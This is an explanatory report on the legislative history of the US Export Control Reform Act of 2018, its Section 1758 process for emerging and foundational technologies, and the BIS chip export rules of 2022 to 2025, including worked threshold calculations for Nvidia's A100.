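# The Senate Banking Committee and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018

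## The Senate Banking Committee and the making of the 2018 Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the US government permanent authority over exports of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. Congress passed it in the summer of 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The same law contained the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which widened government review of foreign investment. ECRA is the legal basis for the US rules that have restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

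Officials call items with both civilian and military applications "dual-use". Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee two examples in *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018). A machine tool that makes parts for commercial aircraft could also make a missile's skin, and a circuit from a mobile phone network might be critical to a military radar. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items. A licence is the government's permission for a particular transfer. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The rules also cover know-how, so explaining a controlled process to a foreign engineer can require a licence.

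The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body led by the Treasury, screens foreign investment coming into the country. At the start of 2018, it reviewed deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, and it could recommend that the President block them.

Before the 2018 Act, export controls had lacked a statute of their own since the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in 2001. Presidents kept the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which grants powers over commerce during a declared national emergency, and they renewed the emergency by notice every year.

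In the Senate, export controls and CFIUS both fall under the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, which Mike Crapo of Idaho chaired in 2018. Senate rules give the committee jurisdiction over export controls and defense production, and CFIUS draws its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls and the Financial Services Committee handles CFIUS. Because the Senate committee oversaw both systems, it could shift a problem from one to the other within a single bill.

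### The dispute over joint ventures

Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced FIRRMA as S. 2098 on 8 November 2017. Most of the bill concerned investment coming into the United States, but one clause covered outbound transfers. Under the U.S. Senate's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (2017), CFIUS would also review any contribution of intellectual property and "associated support" by a US "critical technology company" to a foreign person through "any type of arrangement, such as a joint venture". The clause exempted ordinary customer relationships. A critical technology company was one that made, traded in, serviced or developed at least one critical technology. Critical technologies included items on several existing control lists and unlisted "emerging technologies" that could be essential to the US lead over countries posing a significant threat.

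GovInfo lists three Banking Committee hearings on the bill, on 18, 25 and 30 January 2018. The Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), the printed record of the first, contains the sponsors' full case. Cornyn told the committee that China had studied the limits of CFIUS and worked around them. He said it pressed US companies into joint ventures where they had to share what they knew, and took minority stakes in young firms whose technologies were too new to appear on any control list. He accepted that export controls should remain the first line of defense and wanted CFIUS to be the second. Critics tended to overlook a limit described in his written statement. The bill covered transfers of intellectual property only when they came with the know-how to use it, which he called the "secret sauce", and left transfers of intellectual property alone to export controls.

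James Mulvenon, an analyst of Chinese technology programmes, gave the committee the most concrete example of the worry. He described a US company that strips out the controlled 30 percent of a technology before transferring the rest to a joint venture in China. The company's engineers still know the missing part, and everyone in the venture wants it to succeed. According to the printed record, Senator Chris Van Hollen answered that the law already forbids the engineers from discussing that part without a licence. Mulvenon agreed, but said that enforcement inside a commercial venture in China depends on the good will of the people involved. Both men were discussing technology already on a control list, and engineers would generally have needed no licence to share unlisted know-how.

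The main opponent among the witnesses was Christopher Padilla of IBM, which had a good deal of outbound business to protect. As a Commerce official, he had signed the last major expansion of China controls in 2007. Padilla supported the inbound half of the bill but said the outbound clause could cover the sale of a server to a bank in Singapore or a database licence to a drug company in Switzerland. He said the CFIUS caseload would rise from about 250 a year to many thousands. He agreed that the control lists were out of date. The Defense Department had not updated its Militarily Critical Technologies List since 2011, and the list did not include artificial intelligence or quantum computing. His remedy was to update the lists. Crapo leaned the same way in his opening statement, warning that CFIUS reform should not chill commerce that export control law had traditionally governed.

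Three months later Wolf (2018), in *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process*, made the objection most sharply before a House subcommittee. He argued that the clause would control too much because it applied according to the kind of company making the deal, whether or not the deal transferred any critical technology. He said it would also control too little, because the bill exempted ordinary customer relationships. A company that could not put an emerging technology into a joint venture without review could still sell the same technology directly. Wolf reasoned that technology sensitive enough to justify blocking a venture should be controlled in any type of transaction.

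Both sides were partly right, as a hypothetical deal shows. A US chip firm wants to give a joint venture in China its know-how for a manufacturing step that no control list mentions. Under the law in early 2018, the firm could do so unless the partner or the end use triggered a separate restriction in the EAR. CFIUS had no jurisdiction because no foreigner was gaining control of a US business, and BIS required no licence for the know-how itself. So the gap Cornyn described existed. If the firm counted as a critical technology company, S. 2098 would have let CFIUS review the deal, even before anyone in the government had worked out which manufacturing steps mattered.

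The clause would also cover the same firm contributing routine packaging methods to a venture in Germany, unless CFIUS wrote an exemption. The bill allowed exemptions for allied countries and for transfers that other laws policed adequately, so the flood Padilla predicted was a risk of the drafting, not a certainty. He replied that Congress should settle the scope itself and not leave it to regulators. The sponsors would have more trouble with a case in which the firm drops the venture and sells the manufacturing step to the same Chinese company as an ordinary customer. If regulators read the exemption as Wolf did, the know-how would leave without review. Cornyn's answer that export controls would catch the simpler transfers fails here because the know-how isn't on any control list, which was the reason for the clause.

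Export control handles both variations better. Once BIS lists the manufacturing step, the firm needs a licence to send it to China by any route, and the German packaging venture is unaffected. The weakness is that the firm may transfer everything until BIS lists it. Wolf pointed out that BIS had created the "0Y521" series in 2012 to control an unlisted technology at once and seek allied agreement afterwards. But someone in the government must first notice the technology and describe it precisely enough to regulate. His own testimony in March suggested that this is difficult. When his staff had studied 3D printing and driverless vehicles, they struggled to say which parts deserved control. Opponents of the outbound clause were in effect relying on the government to name the right technologies in time.

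### The Crapo-Brown substitute

By late April the administration was looking for a compromise. An official quoted by FreightWaves, a trade publication, described a special process for joint ventures that would combine elements of CFIUS and export control. The law firm Covington (2018) reported at the time that the Commerce, Treasury and Defense departments and the congressional committees were negotiating mainly over which of the two systems should cover outbound transfers.

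On 11 May, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banking Committee Releases Discussion Draft on CFIUS Reform* (2018), Crapo and the committee's senior Democrat, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, published a draft substitute for the Cornyn-Feinstein text. The draft replaced the outbound clause with export controls. Covington explained that it required the President to set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and gave the Commerce Department authority to control them. At a minimum, exporters would need a licence to send such a technology to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. This requirement covered China. In the case of the chip firm, the draft would have required a licence for the venture only after the process had identified the manufacturing step.

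Cornyn publicly endorsed the draft the day it was released. It omitted the clause he had wanted but kept a statutory requirement to address the technologies that had prompted it, and it still expanded CFIUS's authority over foreign investment in the United States.

Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) attributes the change to a consensus, reached over many hearings, that the CFIUS route would have meant both "over-controls and under-controls". Wolf was by then a partner at the law firm, so this is the winning side's account, but the votes support it. The committee marked up the bill on 22 May and approved it by 25 to 0, according to the Office of Senator Mike Crapo's *Banking Committee Advances CFIUS Legislation*. The release describes a division of labour in which each system would "play to its historic strengths": CFIUS would gain new powers over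 certain investors and buyers, while the interagency process and BIS would handle joint ventures and other outbound deals.

The outbound question, the most contested part of the original bill, hardly came up at the markup. Covington (2018) reports that the substitute received little discussion and that the debate concerned two other amendments. Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania wanted to require Congress to approve any major CFIUS rule before it took effect, but withdrew the proposal after Democrats objected to the delay. Van Hollen wanted to stop the President from easing sanctions on a Chinese telecommunications company until it had gone a year without violating US law and was cooperating with investigators. The committee adopted his amendment 23 to 2. Provisions added to the substitute by the time of the markup also created an advisory board to help identify technologies and required the Commerce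 Department to report to Congress twice a year.

According to GovInfo, Crapo reported the bill "without written report". A committee report normally explains what a bill's terms mean and why the members chose them. The Senate committee left no such explanation of "emerging" and "foundational", which the final law does not define.

### The House bill and the conference

In the House, Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Eliot Engel, its senior Democrat, introduced H.R. 5040, the Export Control Reform Act, on 15 February 2018. Its main purpose was to replace the expired 1979 Act. The text appears in the committee's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018), the record of its 17 April markup. The bill directed the President to control exports, re-exports and transfers of items, and also certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, such as those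 relating to nuclear explosive devices and missiles.

H.R. 5040 also contained a requirement, in section 109, to identify and control "emerging critical technologies". Its statement of policy called for a regular process to find such technologies and to regulate their release whatever the type of transaction. This addressed the under-control problem, and it was published almost three months before the Crapo-Brown draft. Wolf recommended section 109 to two House committees in March and April as the alternative to the outbound clause. Padilla had urged a similar course on the Senate committee in January, before H.R. 5040 existed, though he thought existing powers were sufficient. The idea therefore came from more than one source, but the first bill to contain it came from House Foreign Affairs.

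Royce then had to join his bill to the CFIUS legislation, which belonged to another committee. The House Financial Services Committee approved its own version of FIRRMA, H.R. 5841, on the same day as the Senate markup, and both votes were unanimous. The bill reached the floor on 26 June, and its text in the Congressional Record, *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), included the export control bill as Title VIII. Royce moved its passage, and the House agreed by 400 to 2.

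Senate leaders instead put FIRRMA into the annual NDAA, which the Senate approved on 18 June by 85 to 10. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA)* describes both chambers' routes. The Senate never voted on H.R. 5841 separately, but Covington had reported in May that House negotiators would treat it as their chamber's position when the two chambers settled the final NDAA.

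| Subject | H.R. 5040 (February) | H.R. 5841 (June) | Enacted law (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of policy | Sec. 102 | Sec. 812 | Sec. 1752 |
| Authority of the President | Sec. 103 | Sec. 813 | Sec. 1753 |
| Additional authorities | Sec. 104 | Sec. 814 | Sec. 1754 |
| Licensing | Sec. 107 | Sec. 816 | Sec. 1756 |
| Emerging technologies | Sec. 109 | Sec. 818 | Sec. 1758 |
| Rules against joining foreign boycotts | Secs. 201–204 | Secs. 831–834 | Secs. 1771–1774 |
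| Missile, chemical and biological weapons sanctions | Secs. 301–302 | Secs. 841–842 | Left in the 1979 Act |

The permanent statute came from the House. Sections 812 to 828 of the House bill correspond, in the same order, to sections 1752 to 1768 of the enacted law, and Covington's *Export Control Reform Act Is Finalized in Congress* (2018) calls Royce "the chief architect of the bill". The Senate's bill had no such framework. Covington's summaries of the Crapo-Brown text describe the new process for emerging and foundational technologies, the advisory board and the reporting duty, but no replacement for the 1979 Act. The enacted law left out the House bill's sanctions provisions, and the corresponding parts of the 1979 Act stayed in force under emergency powers.

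Section 1758, the provision on emerging and foundational technologies, has both House and Senate origins. It takes the place in the statute of the House's section 818, and the underlying idea goes back to section 109 of the Royce-Engel bill. Much of its content matches the Senate draft of 11 May: the regular interagency process, the test of being essential to national security, the compulsory licence for embargoed countries, the exception for ordinary sales of finished goods and the report to CFIUS every 180 days. Its name is also closer to the Senate's, since the House heading had included "other critical technologies". Both chambers' bills contained a version of the process by the end of May, as a client note on JD Supra observed, so the wording alone is not enough to establish who wrote each line. Senate Banking is the more likely source of these details, because its draft was public eleven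 days before H.R. 5841 went to markup.

Negotiators released the final text on 23 July. The House approved the NDAA on 26 July by 359 to 54 and the Senate on 1 August by 87 to 10, and President Trump signed it on 13 August as Public Law 115-232. FIRRMA became Subtitle A of Title XVII and ECRA became Subtitle B. Senate Banking contributed most to ECRA by removing outbound technology from CFIUS's remit and writing the export control alternative into a bill that was certain to pass. The general control authority in sections 1753 and 1754, later the legal basis for the chip rules, comes from the bill that Royce and Engel introduced in February.

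## Emerging and foundational technologies: what Section 1758 requires and how it has been used

Section 1758, the enacted form of the Crapo-Brown alternative, requires the government to look for sensitive technologies that the control lists have missed and to control their export. The Act does not define "emerging" or "foundational."

David Hanke, a former Senate aide who worked on FIRRMA, later told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that "emerging" was meant to cover cutting-edge work at start-ups and other small companies. "Foundational" was meant to cover technologies that the export control system treated as less sensitive, even though US companies still had know-how in them that mattered to national security (Hanke 2021, *David Hanke Testimony*).

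### The test and the procedure

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* sets two conditions for these technologies instead of defining them. The technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States", and it must fall outside five classes of "critical technologies" listed in the CFIUS statute, which include weapons and the dual-use items that the US controls by agreement with other countries. BIS's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) describes what remains as lightly controlled items, such as those controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and items labelled "EAR99", which are subject to the regulations but appear on no control list. Most EAR99 items can go to China without a licence.

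The President leads the search, together with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. They must draw on public information, intelligence, what CFIUS has learned from reviewing deals, and the advice of technical committees. Gonzalez and Koren, both directors at BIS, explain in *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis* that in practice a steering committee chaired by BIS expects each member agency to submit candidates. Small groups then examine how mature a technology is, what an adversary could do with it, who else makes it and whether officials could administer a control.

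The statute names three factors that the agencies must take into account:

- the development of the technology in foreign countries;
- the effect that export controls may have on its development in the United States;
- the effectiveness of controls in limiting its spread abroad.

Congress did not weight these factors or set a threshold for meeting them, so the agencies have a good deal of discretion. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

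Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls". It can act immediately through an interim control, for instance by informing a single company that it needs a licence. Commerce chooses the level of control based on the likely users and uses, but it must at least require a licence for exports to embargoed countries, including China, a minimum set in the Crapo-Brown draft. Commerce can still approve applications for those licences. If the applicant is a joint venture, Commerce may require it to name the significant foreign owners of its foreign partners, which addresses part of Cornyn's original concern.

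Commerce may not use the section to control the categories that IEEPA protects, such as informational materials. It can, but need not, require a licence when a company sells a finished item, with the associated technology, that it generally offers to its customers, provides routine integration services, supplies equipment that could not help the recipient produce critical technologies, buys from foreign suppliers who gain no other rights in the technology, or works on industry standards.

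Because the wording makes the exceptions optional, Commerce may require a licence when a chip firm sells its manufacturing step to an ordinary customer in China, even if an exception applies. S. 2098 might have missed such a sale.

The State Department must then propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of governments that agree on common control lists. The two most relevant regimes are the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group, for chemical and biological weapons. If the regime has not added the technology after three years, US officials may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally. Every 180 days, Commerce reports on this process to CFIUS and to eight congressional committees, including Senate Banking.

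BIS could already do much of what Section 1758 requires but had seldom used that power, and Congress mainly added a duty to use it. Akin Gump observed that the section "essentially codifies" the 2012 process for controlling unlisted technologies and gives officials a mandate to make it a priority.

### The effect on foreign investment

A designation also affects foreign investment in US companies. FIRRMA extended CFIUS review to some minority investments in companies that deal in critical technologies and made notification compulsory for certain deals. Any technology that the government identifies under Section 1758 counts as a critical technology. For example, a foreign fund might want a small stake and a board seat in a start-up that makes a sensor no control list mentions. Once BIS lists the sensor, the fund may have to notify CFIUS before it invests, and the start-up needs a licence to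 ship the sensor to China.

Items that BIS controls under a multilateral agreement already count as critical technologies through one of the five existing classes, so the Section 1758 category can extend CFIUS's reach only where the United States imposes controls without such an agreement.

### Two cases

Suppose a university group publishes a faster way to train neural networks, along with the code. The method might pass the two-part test, because it would be as useful for military image analysis as for online shopping and no control list covers it. But all three factors count against control. Foreign laboratories can reproduce the method from the paper, US researchers would need licences to discuss it with foreign colleagues, and a licence requirement could not undo the publication.

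In practice BIS would not reach the point of weighing them, because Commerce must issue its controls under the EAR. According to BIS's *Emerging Technologies*, published technology and the results of fundamental research need no authorisation. If a company keeps the same method secret, the EAR apply and BIS could list it. BIS would then have to define the method narrowly enough to exclude ordinary machine learning, and a foreign rival might still discover it independently.

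Design software for gate-all-around transistors is a better candidate. Engineers use it to turn a description of a circuit's logic into the layout a factory uses to make the chip. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side and so keeps control of it at very small sizes. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes this design as key to chips at 3 nanometres and below. Faster and radiation-hardened chips have uses in defense satellites, which is relevant to the national security condition. Foreign supply was a smaller obstacle than for the published method, because 42 countries had agreed to the control in December 2021, as Cyprus Mail's *US tightens export controls on advanced chip gas turbine engine tech* (2022) reports.

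Chip design programs are distinguished by what they can do rather than by the type of chip they are used for, and BIS conceded that it can be hard to tell whether a given program is "specially designed" for gate-all-around circuits. It limited the control to software specially designed to turn logic into a layout, or to optimise power or timing. It also delayed the control by 60 days and asked industry which features mattered.

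### From categories to controls

BIS began in November 2018, three months after the Act became law, by asking the public how to identify emerging technologies. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) lists 14 categories, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics and hypersonics. The AI entry has eleven examples, such as computer vision, machine translation and "AI chipsets". The notice included AI and quantum computing, the gaps Padilla had pointed to, but only as fields in which BIS would look for specific technologies to control.

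The breadth of the list worried researchers in those fields, and the Senate Banking Committee took up the subject on 18 July 2019. In his opening remarks, *Crapo Statement at Hearing on Export Controls*, Crapo (2019) said that the rulemaking was "not set in stone" and that BIS was very unlikely to designate all AI technology. He called AI difficult to control and looked to Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar, to explain why some parts of it were more controllable than others. He expected the export control specialists Eric Hirschhorn and Nova Daly to assess how BIS could act "while preserving the innovative capacity of the United States". Much as he had in 2018, Crapo was asking for narrow controls on things the government could control. He also reminded the committee that each designation would bring more investment deals before CFIUS.

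BIS did not publish its notice on foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after enactment. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS issues long awaited request for public comment on foundational technologies* (2020) described the work as "still at a conceptual stage". The notice was more concrete than the one on emerging technologies in that BIS named candidates, including semiconductor manufacturing equipment and its software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, and connected many of them to military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela.

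In May 2022 BIS said it would stop classifying technologies as either "emerging" or "foundational" and call them all "Section 1758 technologies". It announced the change in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins that were hard to classify. The toxins occur in nature, which suggested "foundational", but new methods of making and collecting them could count as "emerging". A technology might also be an improvement on existing production at one company and still be in development at another. BIS said that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls, and that the Act did not require it.

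The August 2022 rule followed three months later. Besides the gate-all-around software, it covered gallium oxide and diamond substrates, which allow chips to work at higher voltages and temperatures, and pressure gain combustion, which could make gas turbines more than 10 percent more efficient. Wassenaar members had agreed on all four in December 2021. The designation let BIS publish these controls some months ahead of the rest of that year's Wassenaar decisions. The lawyers Kaniecki and Young (2022) pointed out in *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* that the controls also widened the requirement to notify CFIUS.

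BIS was less consistent about public comment. In May it invited comments on the toxins because Section 1758 requires a comment period. In August it issued the rule without proposing it first, relying on ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on rulemaking. It took comments only on how to implement the software control and did not discuss Section 1758's separate comment requirement.

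### The count

BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* lists 47 controls under Section 1758. Forty-six came from the multilateral regimes, and 24 of those are precursor chemicals.

| Published | Controls | Subject | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | Microwave transistors, post-quantum cryptography, hydrophones, pulse-recovery software, spacecraft | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| January 2020 | 1 | Software for training neural networks on geospatial imagery | United States alone |
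| June 2020 | 25 | 24 precursor chemicals, single-use cultivation chambers | Australia Group |
| October 2020 | 6 | Includes lithography software, wafer finishing and machine tools | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| October 2021 | 1 | Software for assembling genetic material | Australia Group |
| August 2022 | 4 | Gallium oxide, diamond, gate-all-around design software, pressure gain combustion | Wassenaar Arrangement |
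| January 2023 | 4 | Marine toxins | Australia Group |
| December 2024 | 1 | Automated peptide synthesizers | Australia Group |

The control on imagery software was the only unilateral one and the only one aimed specifically at AI. BIS placed the software in its temporary series for unlisted technologies and renewed the control twice while the government sought agreement at the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members did not reach consensus, and the control expired in January 2023.

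The count of 47 depends somewhat on how BIS labels its controls. In September 2024 BIS imposed controls on quantum computers, gate-all-around manufacturing technology and other items alongside several allies. Its notice, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), cites Section 1758 for the duty to seek multilateral agreement, but BIS does not include these controls in the count. Wassenaar decisions need consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States and its partners each adopted similar national controls instead. BIS then lifted the licence requirement for trade with countries that had done so.

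BIS has added nothing to the list since December 2024, although the same web page includes a list of critical technologies released in August 2026. A new rule may be coming. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that in June BIS sent the White House budget office an interim final rule on "Critical Technologies Controls", which the government's regulatory agenda ties to Section 1758. The agenda entry does not identify the technologies. Separately, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

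### The dispute over pace

*Unfinished Business*, a 2021 staff report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, charged that Commerce had been too slow to identify the technologies Congress had in mind. By the middle of that year BIS had issued 37 of the 47 controls, but 36 of those 37 carried out decisions of the multilateral regimes, and most of the 36 concerned chemicals. The delay also affected FIRRMA. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* noted that CFIUS had issued several rounds of new regulations while Commerce was slower to identify the technologies those regulations were meant to protect.

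The counterargument is that broad unilateral lists would do harm and achieve little. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, warned Congress that controls may fail where foreign suppliers offer the same items, and may put US firms at a disadvantage. BIS had already faced this problem with plasma etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon. Gonzalez and Koren recount that in 2015 officials visited a Chinese producer of the machines and a factory that used one, and BIS then removed the national security control. In 2023 it added controls on newer, atomically precise machines that only Wassenaar countries could supply.

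Export controls also burden research, because sharing controlled know-how with a foreign scientist in a US laboratory can require a licence. When BIS controlled quantum technology in 2024, it also issued a general licence that allowed such sharing to continue, subject to annual reports. Controlling everything in the 2018 notice's AI category would have required far broader exemptions.

These are good reasons not to list whole fields, but the critics' case does not require that. Section 1758 allows narrow controls, lets Commerce impose them before allies agree, and lets officials keep them after three years if national security warrants it. BIS used that freedom once, for the imagery software. Waiting made sense for peptide synthesizers, since British and Swedish companies also make them. Waiting is harder to defend when a few companies in the United States and allied countries supply the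 whole market, as with the most advanced chipmaking equipment. BIS named such equipment as a possible foundational technology in August 2020, but chose not to use Section 1758 when it imposed sweeping controls in October 2022.

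## The general power to control exports and the chip rules of 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to restrict exports to China of advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment. In the passage on equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that the rule would "not be published as a Section 1758 technology rule". It said the matter was too urgent for the notice and comment period that a Section 1758 rule would have included. The rule took effect in stages over two weeks, and BIS accepted comments until 12 December.

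BIS cited ECRA as a whole as its authority. It also cited section 1753 for the controls on US persons and section 1762 for skipping the usual rulemaking procedure, but it did not match each of the other controls to a provision. Any argument about which provisions authorize those other controls therefore has to rest on the statute itself.

### The argument from the statute

Section 1753, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires the President to control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The requirement applies to both American and foreign sellers, "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction". The listed examples include joint ventures, so Congress addressed the 2018 dispute in the general control authority as well as in Section 1758.

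The same section covers the activities of US persons, "wherever located", even when no US item is involved. This power is narrower and does not mention chip production. It covers only activities related to specific nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects or, as the text stood in October 2022, foreign military intelligence services.

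Section 1754 sets out the Commerce Department's powers. The department keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. It requires licences, creates exceptions and can tell companies that a particular transaction needs a licence. It can also take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", as long as no other law prohibits it.

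Section 1762 lets Commerce use these powers quickly by exempting nearly everything done under ECRA from the comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and from the lawsuits the APA normally allows. The exceptions mainly concern penalties. The 1979 Act had the same exemption, but according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, it also included a statement of Congress's intent that new controls appear in proposed form for public comment "to the extent practicable". Section 1762 contains no such statement. It does require the President to give advance notice and an explanation of any amendment to the EAR to the two committees that shaped ECRA, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, but not to the public.

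If a chip is subject to US jurisdiction, BIS can immediately list it and require a licence to send it to China. For a chip made abroad, the main difficulty is establishing that jurisdiction.

### An A100 made in Taiwan

Nvidia's A100 is a processor used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs it in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. The October 2022 rule set two tests for such chips, and only a chip that met both needed a licence under the new entry on the control list.

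The processing test multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 4,800. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2021) gives 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The 16-bit figure of 312 trillion gives the same result. Nvidia also advertises twice these speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule counts only the ordinary figures. The A100 therefore exceeds the threshold by 4 percent.

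The other test measures how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding ordinary working memory. This speed matters because training a large model takes many processors working together. The threshold is 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the speed of the A100's NVLink connection. The A100 therefore meets both tests, and BIS would review an application to sell it to China under a presumption of denial.

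If Nvidia shipped the chip from California, the analysis would end there. A shipment from Taiwan to China never touches US territory, and BIS reaches it through the foreign direct product rule. The October 2022 version for advanced chips has three steps:

1. The chip must meet the performance thresholds.
2. It must be the "direct product" of certain listed technology or software under US control, or come from a factory whose plant or major equipment is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software.
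3. The seller must know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or component that is going there.

Nvidia's design technology can satisfy the second step, and so can the machines in the factory. *Out of Control* (Teter 2026) points out that a "major component" of a factory includes any equipment essential to production, even testing equipment. A US-designed inspection machine could therefore be enough, although no part of it ends up in the chip. Once all three steps are met, the Taiwanese chip is "subject to the EAR" and needs the same licence as one from California. Under the 2022 rule, an A100 bound for a customer in Germany did not need a licence if no resale to China was planned.

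If a Chinese company, rather than Nvidia, designs an equivalent chip and hires the same factory to make it, the finished chip still falls under the rule when it is shipped to China, because the factory uses US tools. The Chinese company may also need a US licence to send its design files to Taiwan if it created them with listed US software.

Slowing the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second takes it below the transfer threshold, so the rule for advanced chips no longer applies. Two other foreign direct product rules issued on the same day might still apply. One covers items for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,130 A100s running at their peak rate would reach the double-precision figure. The other rule has no performance threshold and covers 28 Chinese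 organisations on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties that face extra licence requirements. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States, so ordinary export controls would not have stopped these organisations from getting them.

### The US-person control

Even the foreign direct product rule does not cover a machine built without any of the listed US technology. BIS used its power over US persons to restrict some work on such machines. For example, under the October 2022 rule, an American engineer employed by a Japanese toolmaker needed a licence to service such a machine at a Chinese factory that made 14-nanometre processors, even though nothing in the job was subject to the EAR.

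The control applied to US persons who shipped items to such a factory, helped others ship them or serviced them there. It covered factories making any of the following:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory, used for storage, with at least 128 layers;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less.

For the most sensitive deposition equipment, which lays down thin films of metal on a chip, BIS required a licence whatever the factory made.

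BIS then had to connect this work to the weapons listed in the Act. It argued that advanced chips provide the computing power needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China also deliberately combines its civilian and military industries, so an engineer often can't tell where a factory's chips will go. Earlier restrictions generally applied only to people who knew their work contributed to a prohibited use. But Section 1754 allows Commerce to amend a regulation to inform US persons that they need a licence for the kinds of activities that support the listed weapons. BIS used the October rule to notify every US person at once, reasoning that helping advanced chip production in China "could involve" such support.

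### What the later rules added

Each later rule also relied on ECRA's general powers, and most of them extended BIS's control over items.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-transfer test. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by selling China the A800, which kept the A100's processing performance but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. Under the new test, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 needed one. Less powerful chips could also need a licence if they had enough performance per square millimetre. BIS extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A companion rule controlled more chipmaking equipment. It also exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries from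 the US-person control, so the engineer at the Japanese toolmaker would normally no longer need a licence.

The December 2024 rule focused on the equipment and memory that China needed to make its own AI chips. BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, and added 140 entries to the Entity List. It also created two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, one for shipments to China and other embargoed countries and the other for certain companies on the Entity List. Under these rules, which went further than the 2022 version, a machine built abroad could fall under US law because it contained a chip made with US tools. BIS exempted equipment shipped from several countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

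Two rules followed in January 2025. The AI Diffusion rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, then used exceptions and quotas to give close allies easy access and most other countries a limited amount. For the first time, BIS also controlled the weights of AI models, the numerical values a model learns in training. The control covered the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a further foreign direct product rule extended it to some models trained abroad. BIS again relied on the power over items, together with the powers in section 1754 to attach conditions to licences and create exceptions. It abandoned the rule a few months later, before companies had to comply with most of it.

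The Foundry Due Diligence rule dealt with companies that hid a chip's real performance or destination from the factory making it. It required factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if a trusted manufacturer or packager confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an A100 has 54 billion). The rule mainly used Commerce's powers under section 1754 to require compliance measures and obtain information.

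### Did BIS evade Section 1758?

BIS had named both AI chips and chipmaking equipment as candidates for Section 1758, then controlled them without following the procedure Congress had written.

The urgency explanation is not entirely convincing, because BIS could probably have used Section 1758 in October 2022 and still moved quickly. The section allows interim controls, and BIS had issued a rule under it that August without proposing the rule first.

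But the Act does not make Section 1758 the only way to impose such controls. Akin Gump, Wolf's firm, wrote in September 2018 that without the section the administration "would have the same authority" to impose them. The firm added that the section excludes technologies controlled under other authorities, which implies that Congress expected BIS to keep using those authorities. The firm had an interest in how people read the new law, but its analysis came four years before the chip rules, so it was not written to defend them.

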